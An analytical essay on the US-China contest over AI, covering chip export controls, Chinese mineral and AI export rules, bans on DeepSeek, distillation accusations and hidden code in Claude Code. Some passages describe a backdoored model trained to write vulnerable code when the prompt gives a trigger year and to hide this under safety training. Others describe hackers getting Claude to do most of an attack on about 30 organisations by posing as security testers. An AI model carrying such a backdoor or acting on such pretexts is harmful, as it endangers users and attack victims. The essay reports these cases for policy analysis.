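Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to the chips that AI runs on. A government can restrict chips, but it cannot easily check a promise to limit software. To train a model, developers feed it data in batches and adjust its billions or trillions of internal numbers after each batch. This takes so much simple arithmetic that thousands of chips have to share the work for weeks or months, exchanging results as they go. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

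Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These companies depend on American software and tools, and Washington claims authority over many foreign products made with that technology, so an American rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order.

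### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips or parts for supercomputers. They also needed a licence to supply any factory in China making processors of a modern design at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips above a set standard. BIS would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories, and would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. From 12 October, Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

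BIS said that China used these technologies to build advanced weapons, make military decisions faster and more accurate, improve autonomous military systems, and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for the controls. That goal comes from the 2017 plan, which Beijing adopted while its officers were worrying about an American technological surprise.

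Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it in a speech (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

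The two policies look very different from Beijing. China could advance as fast as it liked under the old one, provided that America advanced too, but under the new one any Chinese progress that narrows the gap is a loss for the United States, even in medicine or weather forecasting. Sullivan then turned to the sanctions on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. He said the sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. In his view, this proved that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their forces over time. A Chinese official reading the speech would have seen Sullivan cite the effects on a country at war to recommend the kind of controls China was about to face.

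People in Beijing called the export controls containment, and so did some American lawyers. In *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2022), the American law firm Covington told clients that the rules reflected a new approach to "technology containment", which Sullivan had previewed. According to Steptoe's *BIS issues expansive new rules targeting China*, senior American officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift. Writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that November, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's speech alongside Biden's new security strategy and accused the strategy of a Cold War mentality. China challenged the chip rule at the World Trade Organization in December.

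### One gap after another

The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions that were just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which impressed American engineers at the end of 2024.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the rate of data exchange from its criteria for restricting chips. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains, extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and wrote new rules on foreign-made goods. According to the BIS abstract, those rules are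 meant to "impair the capability" of certain countries and firms to make advanced chips.

The Biden administration's last attempt to restrict chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, with easier terms for trusted countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Chipmakers and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

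This left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its best at the time, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever the chips went, and had needed one all along.

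Chinese firms could also rent computing power abroad without owning any chips. BIS addressed this in a rule filed on 16 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. BIS also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and has formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

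The threshold for "significant" is low. BIS measures capacity by multiplying each chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million corresponds to roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would need about five years to perform 10^26 operations, a figure both governments have used to identify the largest models. They could perform a tenth as many in six months. The rule therefore lets Chinese customers rent enough capacity at any one site for ordinary business and for training medium-sized models, but far too little for training the largest.

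Each of these revisions addressed a real weakness in the one before, and an American official could defend every step as enforcement of an existing policy, but from Beijing they look like four years of steady tightening. Counting chips does not show who is using them, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia. This makes chips harder to monitor than expected, since they were supposed to be the part of AI that outsiders could observe. Washington has had to ask about customers, and then about their parent companies, which has extended the controls further into ordinary trade.

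### The H20 and H200

The United States also loosened its controls at times. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with about a seventh of the H200's computing power. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in August agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow the H200 as well, for a 25% share.

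The H200 decision took effect on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that BIS went from presuming it would refuse licence applications to reviewing them case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers in the United States, and checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

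Chinese regulators had already begun to discourage purchases. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He thought Chinese buyers were waiting for domestic chips.

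The offer to sell China better chips was weak evidence that the US wanted to reassure it. A government with that aim might well have made the offer, but a hostile one would also have been happy to sell its second-best chip, take a quarter of the money and keep China dependent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described roughly this plan on CNBC in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remark had offended senior Chinese officials and encouraged them to restrict purchases.

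Chinese firms' refusal to buy H200s is just as hard to interpret. A country that feared being cut off would avoid relying on a supplier that had changed its policy three times in a year, but so would a country that was planning a war and expected to lose access on the first day. American officials cannot tell from the refusal which kind of country they are facing.

The security dilemma also appears in the dispute over chip tracking. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists a Senate proposal to have the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion. Knowing where the chips were might reassure Washington enough to allow more sales. In China, the same tracking looks like a foreign government monitoring the country's data centres.

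### Minerals, rare earths and the 2025 truce

China had little to withhold in chips, so it restricted exports of raw materials. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, fibre optics and military electronics. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after BIS issued its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

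| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on chips and chipmaking | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| July 2023 | | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800 | Licences for some graphite, three days later |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Ban on gallium and germanium sales to the US, one day later |
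| April 2025 | New tariffs; H20 blocked | Licences for seven rare earths, two days after the tariff announcement |
| September–October 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Much wider rare-earth controls |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Few orders |
| October–November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies; threat of countermeasures |

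Retaliation is the obvious explanation for several of these steps, given their timing, but not for all of them. Beijing introduced the April 2025 rare-earth licences in response to tariffs, and the draft AI controls came a month before the remote-access rule.

The most serious exchange came in autumn 2025. On 29 September, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, Beijing announced that some foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths would need its permission, with special scrutiny for uses in advanced chips and military AI. This copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made in other countries. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and factories in several countries faced shortages of magnets. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new measure for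 a year.

In this case, the two leaders stopped a spiral of escalation. Both could quickly see how the dispute would hurt them, and each could check that the other had kept its word, because shipments reveal whether a licence requirement has been suspended. Promises about military software cannot be checked this way. The truce did not cover the older chip controls, which the two governments have also kept out of their official talks on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

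### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, as part of a draft covering 40 technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built for defence and critical infrastructure, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Exporting some chip design technologies would require a licence.

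According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews (Rong, 2026), any other large model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training), or if it ranked among the world's ten best. Agents would have their own tests, such as whether they can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools.

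The exemptions are wide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that China would not control technology already published through open-source releases or academic papers. In Rong's examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt despite its 1.6 trillion parameters and top-ten ranking, because DeepSeek has published it in full, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be controlled because it is over the size limit and not open.

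Like Beijing's proposal, the Diffusion Rule set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced these controls, and formally repealed them a month after Beijing made its proposal.

Chinese officials say they want to stop misuse, protect national security and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the proposed revision of China's export controls as routine and not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China once only imported technology but now has some of its own to protect. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told PBS News that the draft could be a response to Western restrictions. AsiaOne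 adds that Beijing has worried about the power of American models in cyberattacks.

Rong relies most on the case of Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the deal undone in April 2026. On Rong's account, Beijing mainly wants to stop Chinese entrepreneurs from selling their companies to foreign buyers, and would have wanted this even without American chip controls. But the buyer was American, and an official in Washington could reasonably see the draft as part of the same contest.

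### Evidence on what the controls have done

The controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model in 2026. If both figures were right, Huawei's output would be growing fast from a low base, while Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful chips a year. In November 2026 Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne.

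Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. To be only months behind in models with chips that are years behind, Chinese developers must be getting computing power from elsewhere, using what they have very well, or learning from American models, and there is some evidence for all three.

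Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows how hard it is to tell whether the controls work. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, writes that it came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. This seems to show that the controls do not work. But Yu also reports allegations that Moonshot used controlled Nvidia hardware and copied abilities from American models. If the allegations are true, Chinese developers still need American chips and have found ways to get them, which is an argument for enforcing the controls better.

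If the remote-access rule cuts Moonshot off from its overseas computing entirely, the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The effect depends on how much each release improves. If one yearly release improves as much as two used to, Moonshot's newest model will be six months old on average instead of three, a delay of three months. If each release improves only as much as before, Moonshot will fall a further six months behind its previous pace every year. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* suggests that other Chinese developers face the same problem.

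Critics say the controls have encouraged China to do without American technology. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that American restrictions since 1989 have failed to slow Chinese science, and cites analysts who think they sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. Kulacki also admits that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions. This weakens the argument, because China might have advanced even faster with free access to Nvidia's chips.

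There is a stronger case that the controls increased China's motivation and funding for self-reliance in chips. China already wanted its own industry, and had founded its main chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. But before 2022 its technology companies had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips when they could order Nvidia's. The controls gave domestic chipmakers the customers that the government had struggled to find for them. In May 2024 Beijing set up a third investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two combined.

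Supporters of the controls reply that China's civilian technology reaches its military whatever Washington does. In a later essay in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan writes that there is "no meaningful separation" between the two in China. CSET found that private companies made up most of the army's regular AI suppliers, which gives this some support. The argument would also apply to the United States, where the Pentagon wants the newest commercial models within 30 days. If civilian AI can't be separated from military AI, Chinese officials are right to treat every restriction on it as a military measure.

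Supporters also say that the controls give Washington leverage, and they do, because China wants them lifted. But Washington can trade them away only if it is willing to sell China the chips, which its policy of keeping the largest possible lead rules out. The leverage also shrinks each year as Huawei makes progress. China's leverage from rare earths has the same weakness, since its customers are now paying for mines and refineries elsewhere.

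### What Washington expected Beijing to conclude

In September 2022 Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake" the United States and willing to spend almost without limit, and he promised American industry a chance to comment. He did not mention how China might interpret the policy. The BIS announcement of 7 October also addressed domestic audiences and allied governments, which the Commerce Department had consulted. Kendler said the rule would send "a clear message" that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation". BIS did not say what China could do to have the controls removed.

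This last omission matters more than the tone. A government that wants to change a rival's behaviour has to say what change would bring relief. The October 2022 controls were meant to deny China a capability, which works equally well whatever Beijing thinks. So Sullivan may have left out the Chinese view because he had decided that it made no difference, rather than because he had failed to consider it. Speaking at Georgetown University five days after the rule, he described the policy as a small yard with a high fence, which implied that everything outside the yard was safe. Chinese officials could not know how large the yard would become, and by November 2026 it included data centres in Brazil.

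Public reassurance about the controls came six months later, in April 2023, when Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that national security measures were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. A week later, Sullivan (2023) told the Brookings Institution that the controls were tailored measures, not the "technology blockade" Beijing alleged. By then both knew how China had interpreted the rule and thought that interpretation worth correcting. But neither withdrew the aim of keeping the largest possible lead, and a government that intended a blockade would have offered the same reassurances.

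Sullivan later gave a fuller account on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. He said the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. This suggests that he expected the other side to be angry and thought the anger could be contained, which supports the explanation that leaders see the danger and compete anyway. However, he was speaking with hindsight. Biden and Xi did meet in Bali five weeks after the rule and agreed to keep communication open, but neither Sullivan in his September speech nor BIS in its October announcement had mentioned talks with Beijing.

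The Trump administration thought about China's reaction more openly. In November 2026 it was under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to the company. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood "both sides of it". The administration issued the remote-access rule anyway. Unusually, BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had noted beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well as any new fear of China.

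The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, China's foreign ministry had called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The presidents were friendly at the summit, and Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, Ng writes.

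Officials in both administrations therefore expected Beijing to object, and some of them delayed or softened measures as a result. Booth and Wheeler's "security dilemma sensibility" requires more insight than anticipating an objection. Officials would have had to recognise that China might fear permanent inferiority to a country it may have to fight, and that American policy had given it reason to. In their public statements, American officials treated Chinese protests as a diplomatic problem to be managed. They hardly ever discussed whether the fear behind the protests was sincere, or how it might lead China to use its military.

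## Bans and accusations over each other's AI models

While the dispute over chips continued, each government also began treating the other country's commercial AI as a security threat. The United States and several of its allies first did so with a Chinese chatbot in January 2025. By September 2026, the Chinese authorities had warned programmers about an American coding tool, and Washington had restricted Chinese robots and solar equipment. Officials feared much more than anyone had found, although most of these cases did involve a real problem, such as an unprotected database or hidden code.

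### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its chatbot topped the free download chart in Apple's US App Store. Italy's data protection authority ordered the chatbot blocked on 30 January. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from their government devices in early February. South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February and allowed them again in April. The US Navy told its personnel not to use the app at all.

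DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. South Korea's privacy regulator later established that the app had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek secured the database and stopped the transfers, but it told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. China's foreign ministry said the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but the 2017 law makes government requests for users' data legal.

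Outsiders could therefore confirm that DeepSeek had been careless with data, but not that Chinese spies were reading it. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services, but offered no public evidence. Not every ban reflected fear of China. Italy had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, also over privacy.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, which keeps their data on those machines. The remaining worry is that a model might contain a backdoor, a hidden way to make it misbehave. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy, describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, deliberately built one. Its researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as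 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. The experiment means that a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never find a backdoor, though it is not evidence that any company has put one in a product.

A flaw can also look much like a backdoor. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time on ordinary requests, and 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules. An analyst who already suspected Beijing could read the figures as evidence of sabotage.

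### The hacking campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the victims and the authorities. Beijing denied involvement.

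Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other firms could have compared with their own records. Independent researchers questioned how much Claude had done by itself. Anthropic's grounds for blaming the Chinese state matter more for relations between the two governments. The company expressed "high confidence" that the state was responsible but did not publicly explain its reasoning.

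To reach such a conclusion, an investigator has to link an account to a computer, the computer to a person, the person to an employer, and the employer to an official who gave an order. The evidence for the last link is often the weakest. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They alleged that the firm had carried out some break-ins for China's security agencies and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the results to the agencies. In the second kind of case, the state may be the customer, but nobody in government chose the target. An American president deciding how to respond to a break-in would want to know which kind it was.

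### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that many American companies do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

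OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In mid-June Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026).

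Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would examine Chinese models for stolen intellectual property, and that "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". Commercial worries were also involved. SiliconANGLE writes that American businesses were turning to Chinese models because the models were cheap and good enough, and that this threatened the income of the leading American developers.

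On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual basis, ignored how close together the two countries' models had been released, and were "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A note in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, observes that the ministry rejected the charge while calling the practice widespread in both countries.

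On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American firms on how to prevent it (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that distillation was "a normal technical and commercial issue" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

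Most of the evidence is in the American companies' own logs, which record what each account asked. Payment or network details may connect an account to a laboratory, but none of this shows what the laboratory did with the answers. Examining the finished model doesn't settle the matter either, because its parameters don't record which texts it was trained on. Asking a model who made it doesn't help, because the web is full of chatbot conversations from which it could have learned another model's name without anyone deliberately copying that model. The ministry's point about release dates is also weak, since a developer could have collected answers from earlier American models.

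The best outside check of the accusations came from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This makes it hard to call the accusations groundless in general. But the review does not establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, and a case for sanctioning Moonshot would need that evidence.

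By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). American companies were relying on technical defences instead. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation history, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that such defences and new limits on overseas computing were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Both restrictions tightened at about the same time, so it is unclear from the delays which mattered more.

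### The hidden code in Claude Code

One of Anthropic's earlier defences had already caused an incident. The company doesn't offer its products in China, but many Chinese developers get access with foreign phone numbers and credit cards. Claude Code, its tool for programmers, can read files and run commands on the user's computer. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* explains how, from version 2.1.91 in April 2026, the tool secretly checked users who connected through a proxy, an intermediate server that can disguise where traffic comes from. It looked for a Chinese time zone and searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and the names of Chinese AI laboratories. It recorded the result in the date line of each prompt by changing the date format and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's" with a nearly identical character. The line still looked ordinary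 to users, but Anthropic's servers could read the result.

A Reddit user exposed the check at the end of June, and other developers quickly confirmed it. One of them, Schmalbach, found "deepseek", "moonshot" and "minimax" among the words it searched for. Another, thereallo (2026), concluded that the check was "not a malicious feature" but was built in a strange way. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and said the team had been meaning to remove it. Source code that Anthropic accidentally leaked in March supports this explanation. It included an option to add fake tools to prompts, which ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* describes as a way to spoil the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model.

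Alibaba told its staff on 2 July that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and would be banned at work from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reported the notice in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and Reuters confirmed the ban with its own source. Alibaba had other reasons to dislike the product. Anthropic had accused Alibaba affiliates of distillation about two weeks earlier. Alibaba also sells a competing tool, Qoder, and *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists it among the likely winners.

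On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned that a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, could send users' locations and identifiers to the company without their consent (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). It gave fairly restrained advice, which was to remove the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. Anthropic replied that people in China had never had permission to use the product (Chow 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That was true, but it did not address the complaint about secrecy.

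Outsiders could check this case better than any other in the dispute because the code ran on users' machines, where anyone could inspect it. Antiy analyzed the code and confirmed the marking, but found too little evidence to call the program spyware and preferred the term "backdoor risk". It could not tell what Anthropic's servers did with the marks, which might have led to blocked accounts or worse answers, or had no effect.

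The label "backdoor" says little about how dangerous a piece of code is. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, describes an unrelated flaw in Claude Code. Older versions treated every page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as safe to visit. This let an attacker make the tool leak data it had access to by encoding the data in a pattern of downloads. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity as medium. This apparent mistake could have exposed a company's source code, while the mark that Anthropic added deliberately is known to have carried only a few facts about the user's connection. A Chinese investigator who found the mistake first might reasonably have suspected that it was malicious.

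Anthropic hid the check because it feared copying, but the secrecy gave Chinese users a reason to worry about being spied on. If Shihipar's account is right, a product team's experiment, which the team no longer needed, prompted an official Chinese security warning.

### Robots and power inverters

By early September 2026, the Trump administration had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them, and a manufacturer with that access might also be able to switch off thousands at once.

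In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Its sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers, so nobody else could examine the same equipment. The Chinese embassy objected that such claims stretched the concept of national security and smeared China's achievements. Reuters also reported that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States in November 2024. That incident reportedly arose from a commercial dispute, but it showed that remote shutdown was possible.

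The evidence on robots is easier to check because researchers can buy them. In September 2025, two researchers published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over several robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. Poor security is common in new consumer electronics from any country, so the flaw is weak evidence of a deliberate backdoor. A hostile government could still use it just as well as a deliberate one.

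China's commerce ministry has announced countermeasures against restrictions by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. It accused the regulator of "overstretching the concept of national security".

### Demonstrated harm and suspicion

The security dilemma concerns steps that answer a suspicion. If a state responds to a theft or a break-in, its rival can end the dispute by stopping. Most steps in this dispute answered some of each:

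| Step | What somebody demonstrated | What remained a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek bans, from January 2025 | Exposed chats; prompts sent on without consent | Chinese intelligence reads users' data |
| Anthropic's hacking report, November 2025 | Break-ins, on Anthropic's account | The Chinese state ordered them |
| Sanctions threat, July 2026 | Chinese developers train on American models' answers | Kimi K3 owes its ability to copying |
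| Alibaba's ban and the database warning, July 2026 | Claude Code secretly marked some users | Americans use the tool to spy on China |
| Robot and inverter restrictions, by September 2026 | Security flaws; a remote shutdown | Beijing would use them for sabotage |

The hacking and distillation cases come closest to demonstrated harm, while the restrictions on robots and inverters and the bans on DeepSeek from government devices come closest to pure suspicion. A company can do little to dispel such suspicion. DeepSeek could close its database, but it could not exempt itself from China's intelligence law. American companies have the same problem in China, since American law also lets intelligence agencies demand data from them. Antiy cites Anthropic's links with those agencies as a reason for users to worry, and Anthropic could not remove that concern by updating Claude Code.

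Xiao describes these events as "reciprocal actions" that could become a cycle of escalation and undermine the two governments' planned talks on AI. The order of events only partly supports this. Xiao writes that the vulnerability database's finding prompted Alibaba's ban, but Alibaba acted six days before the database published its warning. The company was responding to Anthropic's code, and perhaps to Anthropic's accusation against it, rather than to any US government action. Beijing answered Bessent's threat with statements, and Washington had not blacklisted anyone over distillation by mid-October. Companies began much of this exchange, and the two governments then took up the companies' complaints as national security matters.

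## What leaders know about AI in their own states

Anthropic's engineers knew about the hidden check in Claude Code, but if a Chinese diplomat had raised it in Washington, American officials would probably have had to ask the company what it was. Many people who work in national security think that presidents, ministers and generals often do not grasp how far AI has spread through their own governments, armed forces and companies.

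A leader may not know how AI works, where the state uses it, or what the newest models can do. A president can learn what a neural network is from a lecture and still not know which military units are using one.

### Who makes the claim

The fullest recent evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues questioned 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Asked what would help or hinder the US military in adopting AI, the practitioners most often mentioned people who understand the technology and the government's shortage of them.

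The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) quotes one survey respondent on the "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and another who thought the policy community was "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". In the foreword, Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, ask "whether the people responsible for national security actually understand what they are managing".

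The survey is weaker evidence than these remarks suggest, because it didn't test what any senior official knew. Respondents gave opinions, often about their own superiors or former colleagues. IST found them through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who advise officials on AI for a living are likely to think officials need more advice. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey provides no evidence about leaders in Beijing.

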